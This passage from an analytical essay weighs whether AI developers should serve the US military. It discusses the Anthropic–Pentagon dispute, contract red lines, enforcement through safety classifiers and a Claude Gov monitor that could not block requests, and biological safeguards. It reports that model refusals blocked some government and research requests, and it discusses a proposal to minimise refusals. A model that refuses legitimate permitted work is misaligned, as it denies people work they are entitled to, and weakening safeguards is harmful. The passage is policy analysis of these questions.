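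They also complicate the claim that companies need governments for intelligence. In the past, governments, United Nations panels and outside investigators learned about weapons work like this from recovered hardware and public sources. Anthropic found it by investigating its own users. A developer may see a project while its engineers are still writing the software, but a government is better placed to discover who employs them. This difference is a stronger reason to share information than the idea that only governments have it. The same reasoning applies to biological misuse, which the Anthropic publication also covers.

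### Does supplying the military speed up the race?

Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, thinks the strategy of a democratic coalition is self-defeating. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), he argues that if the West races for powerful AI, China almost certainly will too, and both will cut corners on safety. Tegmark calls this a "suicide race" because he thinks developers are closer to building AI that matches humans generally than to knowing how to control it. The winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser, but an uncontrolled AI system would be a disaster for both sides, whoever built it.

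Invented numbers can show where he and Amodei disagree. In this example, a state scores +10 for a safe victory, −10 for a safe victory by its rival, and −100 if either side loses control of AI. If the rival races alone, wins, and has a 5% chance of losing control, the state that held back scores −14.5 on average. If both race with equal chances of winning, the possible gain and loss from the contest cancel out, leaving only the risk of losing control. If their haste raises that risk to 10%, racing scores −10 on average, which is better than holding back. At 20%, it scores −20, which is worse.

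Even if a state is certain that its rival will race, it can therefore do better by staying out if joining would add enough danger. The claim that adversaries "will proceed" is not enough to justify racing without an estimate of that added danger. If both states held back and each could verify that the other had, each would score 0, which is better than either result of a race between them. Amodei doubts that such an agreement is possible for AI in general.

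Anthropic accepts part of Tegmark's objection, that a neck-and-neck race would press companies to release models without prudent safety measures and make governments reluctant to regulate. It proposes that American developers hold a lead of 12 to 24 months, which it says would also improve the prospects for talks with China about safety. This lead would give the developers time to be careful, but nothing in the plan ensures that they would use the time that way.

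The other side may also react to the lead with alarm. Anthropic released its model Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026, and the makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix security bugs. Anthropic quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst as saying in response that China was "still sharpening our swords" while its rival had mounted an automatic Gatling gun. In what scholars of international relations call a security dilemma, one state's defensive measures look threatening to another, which arms itself in response. One analyst's remark does not show how Beijing will act, but Tegmark's argument predicts this reaction.

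*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, an essay in the left-wing magazine Current Affairs, questions the division of the world into democracies and autocracies. Amodei himself says that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of their government's AI-enabled repression. The essay replies that repression at home does not make a state a threat to others. It argues that states should be judged by whether they are aggressive, and it regards the United States as aggressive.

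That distinction is sound, although Russia's invasion of Ukraine shows that a state can be both autocratic and aggressive. In one of Anthropic's Chinese cases, the user changed the software's default scenario to targets in Taiwan. Military researchers in many countries model wars that never happen, so this is weak evidence of intent. But the essay does show that the argument for supplying democracies assumes they will use the added power mainly for defence. OpenAI allows for the possibility that they won't, saying it may narrow, suspend or end a partnership if a government persistently departs from its principles.

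The objection that defence work fuels an AI race is stronger against building frontier models than against letting the military use existing ones. China had been investing heavily in AI and chips for years before these contracts. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was also small compared with its commercial revenue, and the company does not depend on defence money at that level to train its next model.

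Military contracts can still make rivals more suspicious of every American model, including the civilian ones, and nobody has a good measure of how much. Anyone who accepts Tegmark's argument should object first to training ever more capable models, which developers would keep doing for commercial customers even if the Pentagon bought nothing. Tegmark does object to government efforts of that kind, and in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (2024) he attacked a proposal by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission for a state-funded programme to acquire AI with general human abilities. The proposal also shows that the state depends on a few firms partly by choice, though reversing that choice would be slow and expensive.

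### From preventing misuse to helping with defence

A developer whose product could help somebody cause an outbreak has a duty to prevent that misuse, but this duty does not automatically extend to helping with national defence. For example, a company that makes an industrial chemical that also works as a poison should secure its stocks, check its customers and tell the police about thefts. Those responsibilities do not oblige it to help the army improve its artillery.

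To prevent misuse, a frontier developer has to build safeguards, report threats and allow tests that only a government can authorise. This duty plausibly extends to some biodefence, because a company that adds to the risk of an outbreak should help to contain one. It does not extend to planning military campaigns or choosing targets, because that work does not stop anyone from misusing the public version of the model. A developer could reasonably refuse such work and still cooperate closely with the state on biology.

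Karp and Zamiska base the wider duty on Silicon Valley's debt to the state. Fairchild, whose chips made early personal computers possible, built reconnaissance equipment for the CIA's spy satellites. For a time after the Second World War, factories in Santa Clara County, in the heart of Silicon Valley, made all of the US Navy's ballistic missiles. This history is good evidence of a debt, but weaker evidence of what today's companies should do in return. Karp and Zamiska also complain that the government has retreated from innovation in medicine and space travel. A developer that used its models to speed up vaccine research would address part of that complaint without doing any military work.

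Karp and Zamiska's better argument is that if a Marine asks for a better rifle, the country should build it, and that it should do the same with software while the public continues to debate military action abroad. On this view, someone who opposes a particular war can still think that the people sent to fight it deserve good equipment. The argument is strongest for tools that protect the soldiers using them, and weaker for tools that change what a government can do to others. Amodei fears, for example, that a handful of people could direct an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation.

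A developer may have a duty to supply the military when few others can, even if it owes the country nothing. If a country's survival depended on one company's model, that company would have a very strong reason to provide it. But OpenAI was willing to supply the Pentagon when Anthropic refused its terms, so the military did not depend on Anthropic alone. If every frontier developer refused, the United States would have to build its own models, compel a company to provide one or use weaker tools. Any duty that arises from scarcity therefore belongs to the developers as a group, and each has some freedom to turn down particular work as long as others are willing to do it.

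## The case for letting the government use models for every lawful purpose

A developer that agrees to supply the military still has to settle how the military may use its model. Supporters of the "all lawful purposes" term say that once a model is in military systems, only the law and the officials who apply it should limit its use, and the supplier should have no veto.

Hegseth's January strategy memorandum for the Department of War (2026) calls for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". It does not require any company to sell. Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a company that makes itself part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

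### Officials answer to voters

The argument from democratic accountability is about who has the right to decide. In his post of 27 February, which the Northern District of California order reproduces in full, Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He wrote that the commander-in-chief and the American people would determine the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Emil Michael wrote that Amodei wanted "to try to personally control the US Military". According to Fortune (2026), he also described Claude's constitution, which sets out the values Anthropic builds into the model, as a plot to "impose on Americans their corporate laws".

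O'Neill (2026), the institute's chief legal affairs officer, made the point more calmly in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*: "In matters of national defense, operational control can't rest with a private permission structure."

Voters can remove a president who misuses AI, and Congress can withhold money or change the law, but the public doesn't elect a company's board. People who like Anthropic's two red lines might object if an executive they distrust used the same power, for example to bar the military from using a model to defend a particular ally.

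But a clause that both sides have signed is different from a veto over each operation. The Pentagon awarded Anthropic its 2025 agreement with the red lines in place, and Amodei said the company had never tried to limit the military's use "in an ad hoc manner". LLMBase, citing court documents, reported that Anthropic also proposed contract language in March that would have expressly given up any right to control or veto operational decisions. Officials can refuse to sign a clause they dislike, so they keep the final decision about what to buy.

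Congress has also chosen a purchasing system in which suppliers' terms count. Four technology trade associations point out in TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) that federal law has favoured commercial products for over thirty years, and that companies traditionally sell these on commercial terms. This answers the charge that a supplier's conditions are inherently undemocratic. It helps less with whether a supplier should set conditions about war, which Congress probably did not have in mind when it made software easier to buy.

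Secrecy is a more serious problem for the argument, because voters cannot punish decisions they never hear about. In a court brief supporting Anthropic, attached to the *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology argue that the executive branch often decides in secret what counts as lawful in national security. After the attacks of September 2001, government lawyers secretly approved the National Security Agency's warrantless wiretapping and the CIA's torture programme. The public saw the legal reasoning only years later.

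The two groups were writing about surveillance, but their point also applies to classified biodefence. Governments have good reason to keep some of that work secret, because a list of gaps in a country's defences would help an attacker. That secrecy also makes it hard for voters to judge whether officials have stayed within the law.

Secrecy is a better argument for closer scrutiny by Congress and the courts than for letting the supplier decide how its models are used. Anthropic cannot see what the Pentagon types into Claude Gov, and secrecy does not make its executives any more accountable to the public. Brianna Rosen of Oxford University argues similarly in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* that contract terms cannot replace proper rules for military AI, and that companies have tried to impose limits because those rules are missing.

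### Whether existing law is enough

The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the department had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in deploying autonomous weapons. Michael promised the department would "ALWAYS adhere to the law", as Zeale reported, and said no single company's wishes would sway it. If existing law already rules out the worst uses, a supplier's ban only adds a second authority that may interpret the rules differently.

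This argument is weak for surveillance because the law has not kept up with the technology. The main statute protecting stored electronic communications, which dates from 1986, requires agencies to get a warrant, court order or subpoena before demanding certain data from communications companies, but it does not stop them from buying data from commercial brokers. The ACLU and CDT report that several parts of the Pentagon have bought records that can reveal Americans' web browsing. AI can combine such records with location data and social media posts in moments, a task that might have taken analysts weeks or months. The result could be lawful even if most people would call it mass surveillance.

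The law on autonomous weapons also has gaps. Rosen notes that the Pentagon's directive requiring rigorous tests of these weapons is internal policy. No statute contains the same requirement, so officials can change the directive without asking Congress. Hegseth's memorandum created a "Barrier Removal Board" with the power to waive non-statutory requirements that slow the adoption of AI.

The argument is much stronger when applied to biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention and the US criminal statute both forbid them outright. Both also define the offence by its purpose, so a new tool does not open the kind of gap that data brokers opened in the 1986 law. On paper, a contract that permits every lawful use excludes biological weapons just as a developer's own ban does.

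A lawful-use term and a developer's ban could still differ in who interprets the law. A classified laboratory might want a model's help in studying a dangerous pathogen so that it can prepare a vaccine. The statute permits protective work, so somebody has to judge whether the project is protective, which can be difficult even for people who know all the facts. Government lawyers make that judgement under the lawful-use term, whereas under a developer's ban the company could in principle take a stricter view and end the contract.

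Government lawyers have stretched the meaning of ordinary words before. Congress once let the government demand business records "relevant" to foreign intelligence investigations, and officials secretly interpreted this to include records of nearly every domestic telephone call. Officials could interpret "protective" just as broadly, although the civil liberties groups give no example involving biology.

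Outside checks would also be weak. People who challenge secret surveillance struggle to prove that the government watched them, and the government may ask the court to dismiss their case to protect state secrets. A secret biology project might have no identifiable victim unless something went wrong. The prosecutors who enforce the criminal ban belong to the executive branch, and the Convention has no inspectors.

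A ban in the developer's contract would do little about this, because it would repeat a prohibition that is already clear without revealing what happens inside a classified laboratory. A company that cannot see how the government uses its model would probably learn of a breach only from a whistleblower or the press. A developer therefore loses less by giving up a contractual ban on biological weapons than by giving up one on surveillance, where the law permits much more.

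### A model that may refuse in a crisis

The Pentagon also argues that a supplier's restrictions make its model unreliable. Parnell called the lawful-use term a "simple, common-sense request that will prevent Anthropic from jeopardizing critical military operations". *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic*, a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, cites, for example, a defence official who said Michael had asked whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a nuclear missile heading for the United States. The official described Amodei's answer as an offer to work it out over the telephone. Anthropic called this account "patently false" and said it had agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defence.

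As Thayer describes it, the institute's brief argues that a supplier able to withhold, alter or set conditions on critical technology creates an operational risk even if it does not intend sabotage. This argument does not depend on the disputed conversation. An analysis in Lawfare that found serious legal problems with the government's actions still granted that Claude posed "some concerning vendor reliability issues". The D.C. Circuit majority also accepted a version of this concern.

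The lawful-use term deals with only some of the ways a supplier could let the military down. It would help an officer who hesitates because a contract seems to forbid what he wants to do, which could matter a great deal if he has only minutes to decide. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company told the appeals court it has no "kill switch" for models the Pentagon has deployed. If that is true, the term is not needed to prevent a remote shutdown.

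The lawful-use term also would not by itself change how a model behaves. According to Lawfare, the government was also worried about undisclosed guardrails in Anthropic's products. A company could sign the term and still deliver a model whose training makes it refuse certain requests. The Pentagon can check for such refusals before deployment, but Hegseth's memorandum calls for the newest models to be in service within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time to check.

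Reliability can also be a reason for restrictions. Amodei told Michael in January that Anthropic's proposed limits came from its knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". A weapon that attacks the wrong target is at least as unreliable as one that fails to fire. Hegseth accepts some of this danger in his memorandum, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". His judgement about war is defensible, but it is hard to reconcile with the complaint that Claude is too unpredictable to trust. The trade associations found a similar tension in the Pentagon's decision to call Anthropic an urgent risk while requiring it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months.

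In biology, an unwanted refusal is most likely to come from a safeguard against misuse. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had stopped several scientists whose research with its models could have helped to develop biological weapons. Volz wrote in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that the company could not tell whether the work was legitimate. If any of those scientists were working on a vaccine, the safeguard blocked useful research.

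Even a low rate of mistaken refusals could matter in an emergency. If health officials sent a model 50 legitimate requests during an outbreak, and it refused 1% of such requests at random, the chance of at least one refusal would be about 40%. The officials might lose only a few minutes if they could ask another model or a colleague, but they could lose much more time if an automated system was doing the work overnight and stopped at the first refusal.

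The lawful-use term would not solve this problem, because a model may still refuse a question that the contract permits. When the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ran into refusals, Anthropic dealt with them without giving up its two red lines. A developer can check that a customer is a public health agency much more easily than it can check a stranger's motives. Health agencies would therefore gain more from a version of the model that suits their work, and from testing it before an outbreak, than from a broader contract clause.

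### Buying from another supplier

A government that finds a supplier's terms unacceptable can buy from somebody else. "The solution to that problem is to cancel the contract," said Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Rosen also notes that the Pentagon could have ended the agreement or invited new bids. People who make this reply accept much of the accountability argument, since elected officials would still decide what the military needs and who provides it, and they object only to punishing a company for declining.

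TechNet and the other associations argue that nothing in procurement law lets the Pentagon treat a dispute over commercial terms as a supply chain risk. If it can, they warn, technology companies will reconsider whether government work is worth the danger. They have an interest in saying so, because many of their members sell to the government and use Claude. But they also describe a practical problem for contractors, who use Claude to write and test software and often cannot readily tell which code it helped produce. Removing it from their military work is therefore much harder than uninstalling a program.

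Punishing the seller can also harm biodefence. After Trump's order of 27 February, the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, announced that it would disable its version of Claude. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees Los Alamos, told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models. Neither agency had been involved in the dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons. The court in San Francisco has since blocked the government-wide ban.

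The government can buy elsewhere only while another capable supplier accepts its terms. Defence officials said in February that Google, OpenAI and xAI had agreed to "all lawful purposes" for unclassified work, and that xAI had signed a deal for classified systems. If every frontier developer insisted on the same restriction, they would together be setting a limit on the military that no voter had approved, which would make the accountability argument much stronger. Congress could then write the limit into law or forbid suppliers from imposing it.

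## The case for cooperating within fixed red lines

A developer can sell to the military and forbid a few uses in the contract. Anthropic took this position in its dispute with the Pentagon. OpenAI says it has red lines too, although its contract contains the lawful-use term that Anthropic refused. People who favour red lines accept most of the case for supplying national defence. They think a few uses are so harmful or unsafe that a supplier should rule them out in advance, while the customer remains free to choose another supplier.

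### Anthropic's two exceptions

Anthropic gave a different reason for each of its red lines. Amodei objected to mass surveillance of Americans on principle, as incompatible with democratic values. He objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because current models are too unreliable to choose and attack targets by themselves. He called partly autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, vital to defending democracy. He also said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make fully autonomous systems more reliable, but that the Pentagon had not accepted.

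As models improve, the objection to autonomous weapons gets weaker because it rests on reliability, while the objection to surveillance gets stronger because a better model can assemble a fuller picture of somebody's life from scattered records. A supplier that refuses on grounds of reliability should therefore explain what would change its mind. Amodei's statement gives no error rate or test that a weapon would have to meet, which leaves Anthropic to decide alone when the line should move.

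The reasons also overlap. According to the Northern District of California order, Anthropic also feared that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, which is a worry about reliability. Amodei doubts that autonomous weapons can exercise the judgement of trained soldiers, so he wants oversight as well as accuracy, and even a very accurate weapon might not satisfy him.

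The Pentagon said it wanted neither use, and Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a god complex* (2026) suggested that part of the disagreement may therefore have been about definitions. The German broadcaster DW quoted the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying that mass surveillance of Americans "is illegal". Amodei was worried about legal mass surveillance, which relies on bought data. Shortly before the deadline, the Pentagon sent new contract language that it presented as a compromise, but an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune that the new language came with "legalese" that would let officials disregard the safeguards at will.

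### OpenAI's three limits

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published the day after the company reached its deal, lists three red lines. They rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as those in a "social credit" system. OpenAI says the first two are the same as Anthropic's.

OpenAI's published contract wording is narrower than this summary. It allows the Pentagon to use the models "for all lawful purposes" and bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon directive that the contract cites requires rigorous testing but does not ban autonomous weapons. The limit on other high-stakes decisions also depends on law, regulation and Department policy.

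OpenAI strengthened the surveillance clause within days. The original wording ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information but did not clearly cover data bought from commercial brokers. On 2 March the company announced an addition that bars the Pentagon from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans and expressly covers commercially acquired personal data. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement to use OpenAI's services.

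The revised clause seems to go further than existing law on bought data, so OpenAI did obtain a limit of its own. But the word "intentionally" leaves a gap, because an analyst who studied foreigners' messages and incidentally collected many Americans' replies might not be in breach.

| | What Anthropic sought | What OpenAI agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with bought data |
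| Weapons | No fully autonomous weapons | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Other decisions | No red line | No high-stakes decisions that the same rules reserve for a person |
| Where the model runs | On systems that the Pentagon and its contractors control | In the cloud only, with safeguards that OpenAI runs |
| What the developer can see | Nothing directly | Enough to check the red lines, according to OpenAI |

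OpenAI also says that its contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes to them cannot loosen its restrictions. In the published wording, only the weapons directive has a version date, January 2023. The surveillance laws appear only by name, so a government lawyer could argue that the contract includes any changes Congress later makes to them.

### Who can enforce a limit

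A contract clause lets a supplier complain, sue or leave if the customer breaks it, but the supplier first has to find out. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that Bloomberg News asked Amodei about an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war with Iran. He said he did not know whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in the strike. A supplier that discovers a breach may still be unable to prove it. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who supports Anthropic's limits, concedes that suing for breach of contract over classified actions is hard.

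A clause that refers to existing law leaves most of the interpretation to government lawyers and most of the enforcement to Congress and the courts. It still helps the supplier, because unlawful use becomes a breach of contract, which gives the supplier a reason to leave. But leaving may be its only remedy. Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, calls this an "enforcement paradox" (Duffy, in *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*). OpenAI's only way to make the government respect its contract is the freedom to walk away, but the government punished Anthropic, which had assumed it had the same freedom.

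A technical limit blocks a prohibited request whether or not anybody discovers what the customer was trying to do. OpenAI relies on such limits more than Anthropic did. It runs and updates its own safety classifiers and does not install its models on "edge" devices, such as a computer inside a drone. OpenAI argues that this makes its red lines easier to enforce than those in Anthropic's original contract. The court record supports part of that claim, since the monitor on Claude Gov could not block anything.

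Contrary to OpenAI's claim, a cloud-only model could power a fully autonomous weapon if the weapon had a dependable link to the data centre. Keeping the model off the weapon does make this harder, especially where an enemy is jamming communications.

Technical limits also work better for some uses than for others. A filter can often recognise a dangerous biological topic from the words of a request, although it will block some legitimate researchers too. But a request to summarise a person's movements may look the same whether that person is an American citizen or a foreign spy, and a request to identify a vehicle in a photograph does not show whether a human will check the answer before anybody fires. Whoever enforces a limit on surveillance or autonomy therefore needs to know the context of the request.

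OpenAI's answer is to keep its own security-cleared engineers and safety researchers involved. The Intercept, which obtained more than 400 pages of contract documents through a lawsuit, found an amendment of 27 February that allows OpenAI engineers to work at military commands and help government staff use the system. These engineers could notice misuse, but they would also be helping the people they were watching. The amendment has a section called "System Oversight", but the government blacked out all of it, so the public cannot tell what OpenAI may inspect or stop.

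Judging by the published terms, Anthropic wanted a broader limit on weapons than OpenAI has, but it had little power to enforce that limit. OpenAI has stronger means of enforcing its narrower one. A supplier that cared most about preventing autonomous attacks would want both Anthropic's wording and OpenAI's controls.

### Where biological weapons stand

In their general usage policies, Anthropic and OpenAI forbid all users to develop biological weapons with their models. The Pentagon did not contest this. A court order excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) traces Hegseth's designation to Anthropic's refusal to authorise two uses, mass domestic surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare.

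If the restrictions that Anthropic gave up during the negotiations included a clause on biological weapons, the practical loss was small, because the clause only repeated the law.

Anthropic's more important limit on biological weapons is in the model itself. The D.C. Circuit opinion distinguishes the limits Anthropic writes into contracts from those it builds into Claude, and gives making biological weapons as an example of a task the company has disabled. A built-in refusal stays in place whatever the contract permits, unless the developer supplies a different version of the model. Anthropic could therefore have signed the lawful-use term and kept its refusal on biological weapons, but not its limit on surveillance, which relied on the contract.

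In the same opinion, the majority also treated Claude's built-in limits as support for the finding of risk, noting that the limits had more than once stopped Claude from performing tasks that government users requested. Officials could use that reasoning against a biological safeguard that nobody objected to during the negotiations.

### Does one concession lead to another?

A developer that lets the law decide how the military may use its models gives up the principle that its own judgement should count, which it might need later. Officials could ask why that judgement should count in biology if it does not count in surveillance. OpenAI and Google have also relaxed their military policies, and both now supply the Pentagon.

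But those changes concerned ordinary military work, and neither company has lifted its ban on biological weapons. The reasons for that ban are also separate from the argument over surveillance. A treaty and a criminal statute support it, and the developer has its own strong interest in not contributing to a catastrophe. A company can accept that officials should interpret surveillance law and still refuse to help anybody make a pathogen more dangerous.

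A general promise to minimise refusals would threaten biological safeguards more directly. Two documents released to The Intercept indicate that the Pentagon asked OpenAI to minimise how often its model refused military requests. The Pentagon and OpenAI said that the documents were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract contains no such provision.

If a developer accepted such a clause, its engineers would have to reduce the number of refusals. They would have an obvious reason to loosen the biological safety classifier, because it blocks requests by subject and would therefore stop many lawful requests from a defence laboratory. They could carefully make exceptions for particular teams whose work the company had checked, or they could weaken the filter for every military user. A developer that wants to preserve its biological safeguards should therefore worry more about a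 clause like this than about the words "all lawful purposes". OpenAI says it retained full discretion over its safeguards, which is the right term to insist on.

### Whom the limits protect

Anthropic's surveillance limit covers only Americans, and OpenAI's covers "U.S. persons and nationals", so neither protects a German in Berlin or an Iranian in Tehran. Amodei expressly supports using AI for lawful foreign intelligence.

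A defender of the limits can reply that a government has powers over its own citizens that it lacks over foreigners. It can arrest them and use what it learns to weaken its opponents and stay in office. Domestic surveillance therefore threatens the elections that are supposed to keep the government in check. This reply explains why a democracy should fear domestic surveillance more than surveillance of foreigners, but not why foreigners should have no protection at all.

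The limit on autonomous weapons protects people of any nationality, but it does not restrict most of warfare. The Intercept cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Anthropic's models in the bombing of Iran, including for "target identification". That use crossed neither red line if a person approved each target.

Human approval can also involve very little scrutiny. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said in October that planning 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours (Stan (2026), in *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). That is about 14 seconds per strike. Sankar was describing planning, and other people may check the targets separately. He offered the figures to show that AI does not pick the targets. But a rule that forbids only full autonomy would allow a person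 to approve nearly everything the software proposes.

The ban on biological weapons has no comparable gap, because it applies whoever the user is and whoever the victims would be.

### Whether a company may set them

The objection that elected officials should decide how a country defends itself is weaker against Anthropic's argument about reliability than against its argument about surveillance. The developer has knowledge about reliability that officials need, and an engine maker that refuses to sell an unsafe engine for aircraft is not taking control of aviation. The developer may also understand better than most people how AI could be used for surveillance, but it has no special authority over how much privacy Americans should have.

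Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that nobody, including the company, has a duty beyond what the law requires to take part in something they believe is wrong. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considers the "all lawful use" language that the Pentagon demanded highly unusual for a contract (*A Tale of Three Contracts*).

These replies defend a right to refuse, but they do not show that private contracts are a good way to govern surveillance and war. Duffy thinks Congress should set the boundaries, and that a company's terms of service cannot and should not do so. She also thinks the government should respect the contracts it signs in the meantime. These views are consistent, because a supplier's limits can be a reasonable stopgap until there is a law. By 27 February, however, lawmakers seemed to have contributed only a letter in which four senators urged the two sides to keep talking, so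 the stopgap could last a long time.

### Are the limits empty?

Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, told The Intercept that the contract records cast some doubt on the limits the companies claim to have placed on the Pentagon. In July 2025 Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each signed an agreement worth up to $200 million to build prototypes for the military. The agreements provide for joint exercises and briefings in both directions, and the companies also agreed to forecast the risks of their own future products. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, said that relying on companies for such forecasts is a conflict of interest.

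Goodfriend pointed out that the agreements also cover refining models for "autonomous systems", and that Anthropic and OpenAI were still talking about firm red lines long after they had signed. But "autonomous systems" is broad enough to include reconnaissance drones and software agents, and Anthropic never objected to research on autonomous weapons. The records are good evidence that the companies are the Pentagon's partners as well as its suppliers, but weaker evidence that their red lines are insincere.

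A clause that the supplier cannot police may still influence the customer, because officials and their lawyers read contracts. The D.C. Circuit majority wrote that a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms barred a use of Claude in one overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would perform as needed. Although Anthropic did not object to that use, the episode suggests that the Pentagon took the clauses seriously. The months it spent trying to remove them may also reflect a dislike of suppliers setting limits at all, whatever those limits did in practice.

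A supplier's threat to leave is credible only to the extent that it can afford to leave. In October, 17 former officials from both parties urged the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider the ruling in the Pentagon's favor, warning that it would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent (2026), in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*). A supplier that may lose its other military customers as well as the disputed contract will be slower to insist on its terms.

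### Replacing Claude

If one developer refuses work that another company will do, the refusal may change only who gets paid. The Pentagon did replace Claude, though more slowly than it planned.

In February one official admitted that replacing Anthropic would be difficult because its rivals were "just behind" in specialised government applications (Axios, *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026). In March the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, expected to need more than a month just to start moving away from the Anthropic tools in use in Iran (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). Scientific American said that staff had to remove Claude from each system separately, and that any replacement needed security approval before it could handle classified data.

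Other suppliers soon signed up. In May the Pentagon made agreements for its classified networks with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX and Reflection, a start-up that makes open-weight models (DW). Oracle became the eighth company (The Decoder, *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"*). On 31 August the Pentagon announced that ChatGPT and xAI's Grok had joined Google's Gemini on the unclassified GenAI.mil platform (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*).

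On 10 September Emil Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The work on Maven, a Palantir system that sorts and analyses intelligence, had moved "months ago". The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon had planned to finish by the end of August but was late because Claude was part of so many systems, according to a Korean account of the BBC's story (정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*). On 11 October Sankar said that Claude had "already been replaced" with no operational impact.

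Other evidence makes it less certain that the break was complete. The San Francisco court record includes news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began using Anthropic's Mythos model around April, after the designation. It is unclear whether Michael took this into account in his 90% figure. If the agency still uses Mythos, the Pentagon has removed Claude from its main systems but has not stopped using Anthropic's models completely. The reported use of Claude in the Iran war is easier to reconcile with the ban, because Trump gave the military six months to phase Claude out.

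The claims about quality are also hard to check. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than either, but he gave no measurements. Both he and Sankar, whose company advertises switching between models, had an interest in presenting the change as a success. Another official told Vincent that Claude on a home computer could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. That comparison is mostly about the software around the models, since GenAI.mil did not let this official build agents or connect the model to an inbox.

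### What the refusal changed

The military lost very little from the refusal. The Pentagon kept Claude until it had replacements, as Anthropic had offered. There is no public evidence that the refusal prevented an operation, or that another company's model has since been used in either of the ways Anthropic ruled out.

It may have had more effect on the terms a rival obtained. On 26 February Amodei cited the purchase of Americans' data as an example of surveillance that the law still permits. Four days later OpenAI announced a clause that forbids the Pentagon to use its models for such surveillance. OpenAI was plainly responding to Anthropic's objections, because it answered them one by one in its announcement. But the timing does not prove that Anthropic caused the change, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already admitted that the original deal was "definitely rushed". OpenAI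 also said it had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company.

It is unclear whether the other suppliers have comparable limits. The Decoder presumed that they had accepted the same terms as OpenAI. One of them said its agreement requires human oversight in certain situations, according to Emirates 24/7's *Pentagon inks AI deals with Google, Microsoft, AWS, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX*. The Intercept obtained Google and xAI documents that contain no oversight section like OpenAI's, but in September it was still waiting for the two companies' agreements covering classified networks.

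The dispute has also made a developer's next refusal less effective. Michael said relying on a single model was a mistake, and the Pentagon now has several suppliers that it can make compete with one another. According to Sankar, it also uses open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. The maker of an open-weight model can write a red line into its licence, but it cannot monitor how the customer uses the model or withdraw it.

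A red line is most effective when competing suppliers hold it too. Suppliers are unlikely to agree on surveillance and autonomous weapons, because the law permits some of what Anthropic refused and the Pentagon could look for a company with looser terms. Agreement is much more likely on biological weapons, because the leading American developers all prohibit them and a rival that offered to help make one would be committing a crime.

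## The case against military work by AI developers

Opponents of military work doubt that a developer can hold to a few red lines once its model runs on a classified network. Some would refuse to supply armed forces at all. Others would refuse classified work, or any part in choosing targets. These narrower refusals would still leave a developer free to help a public health agency.

### From Project Maven to the letters of 2026

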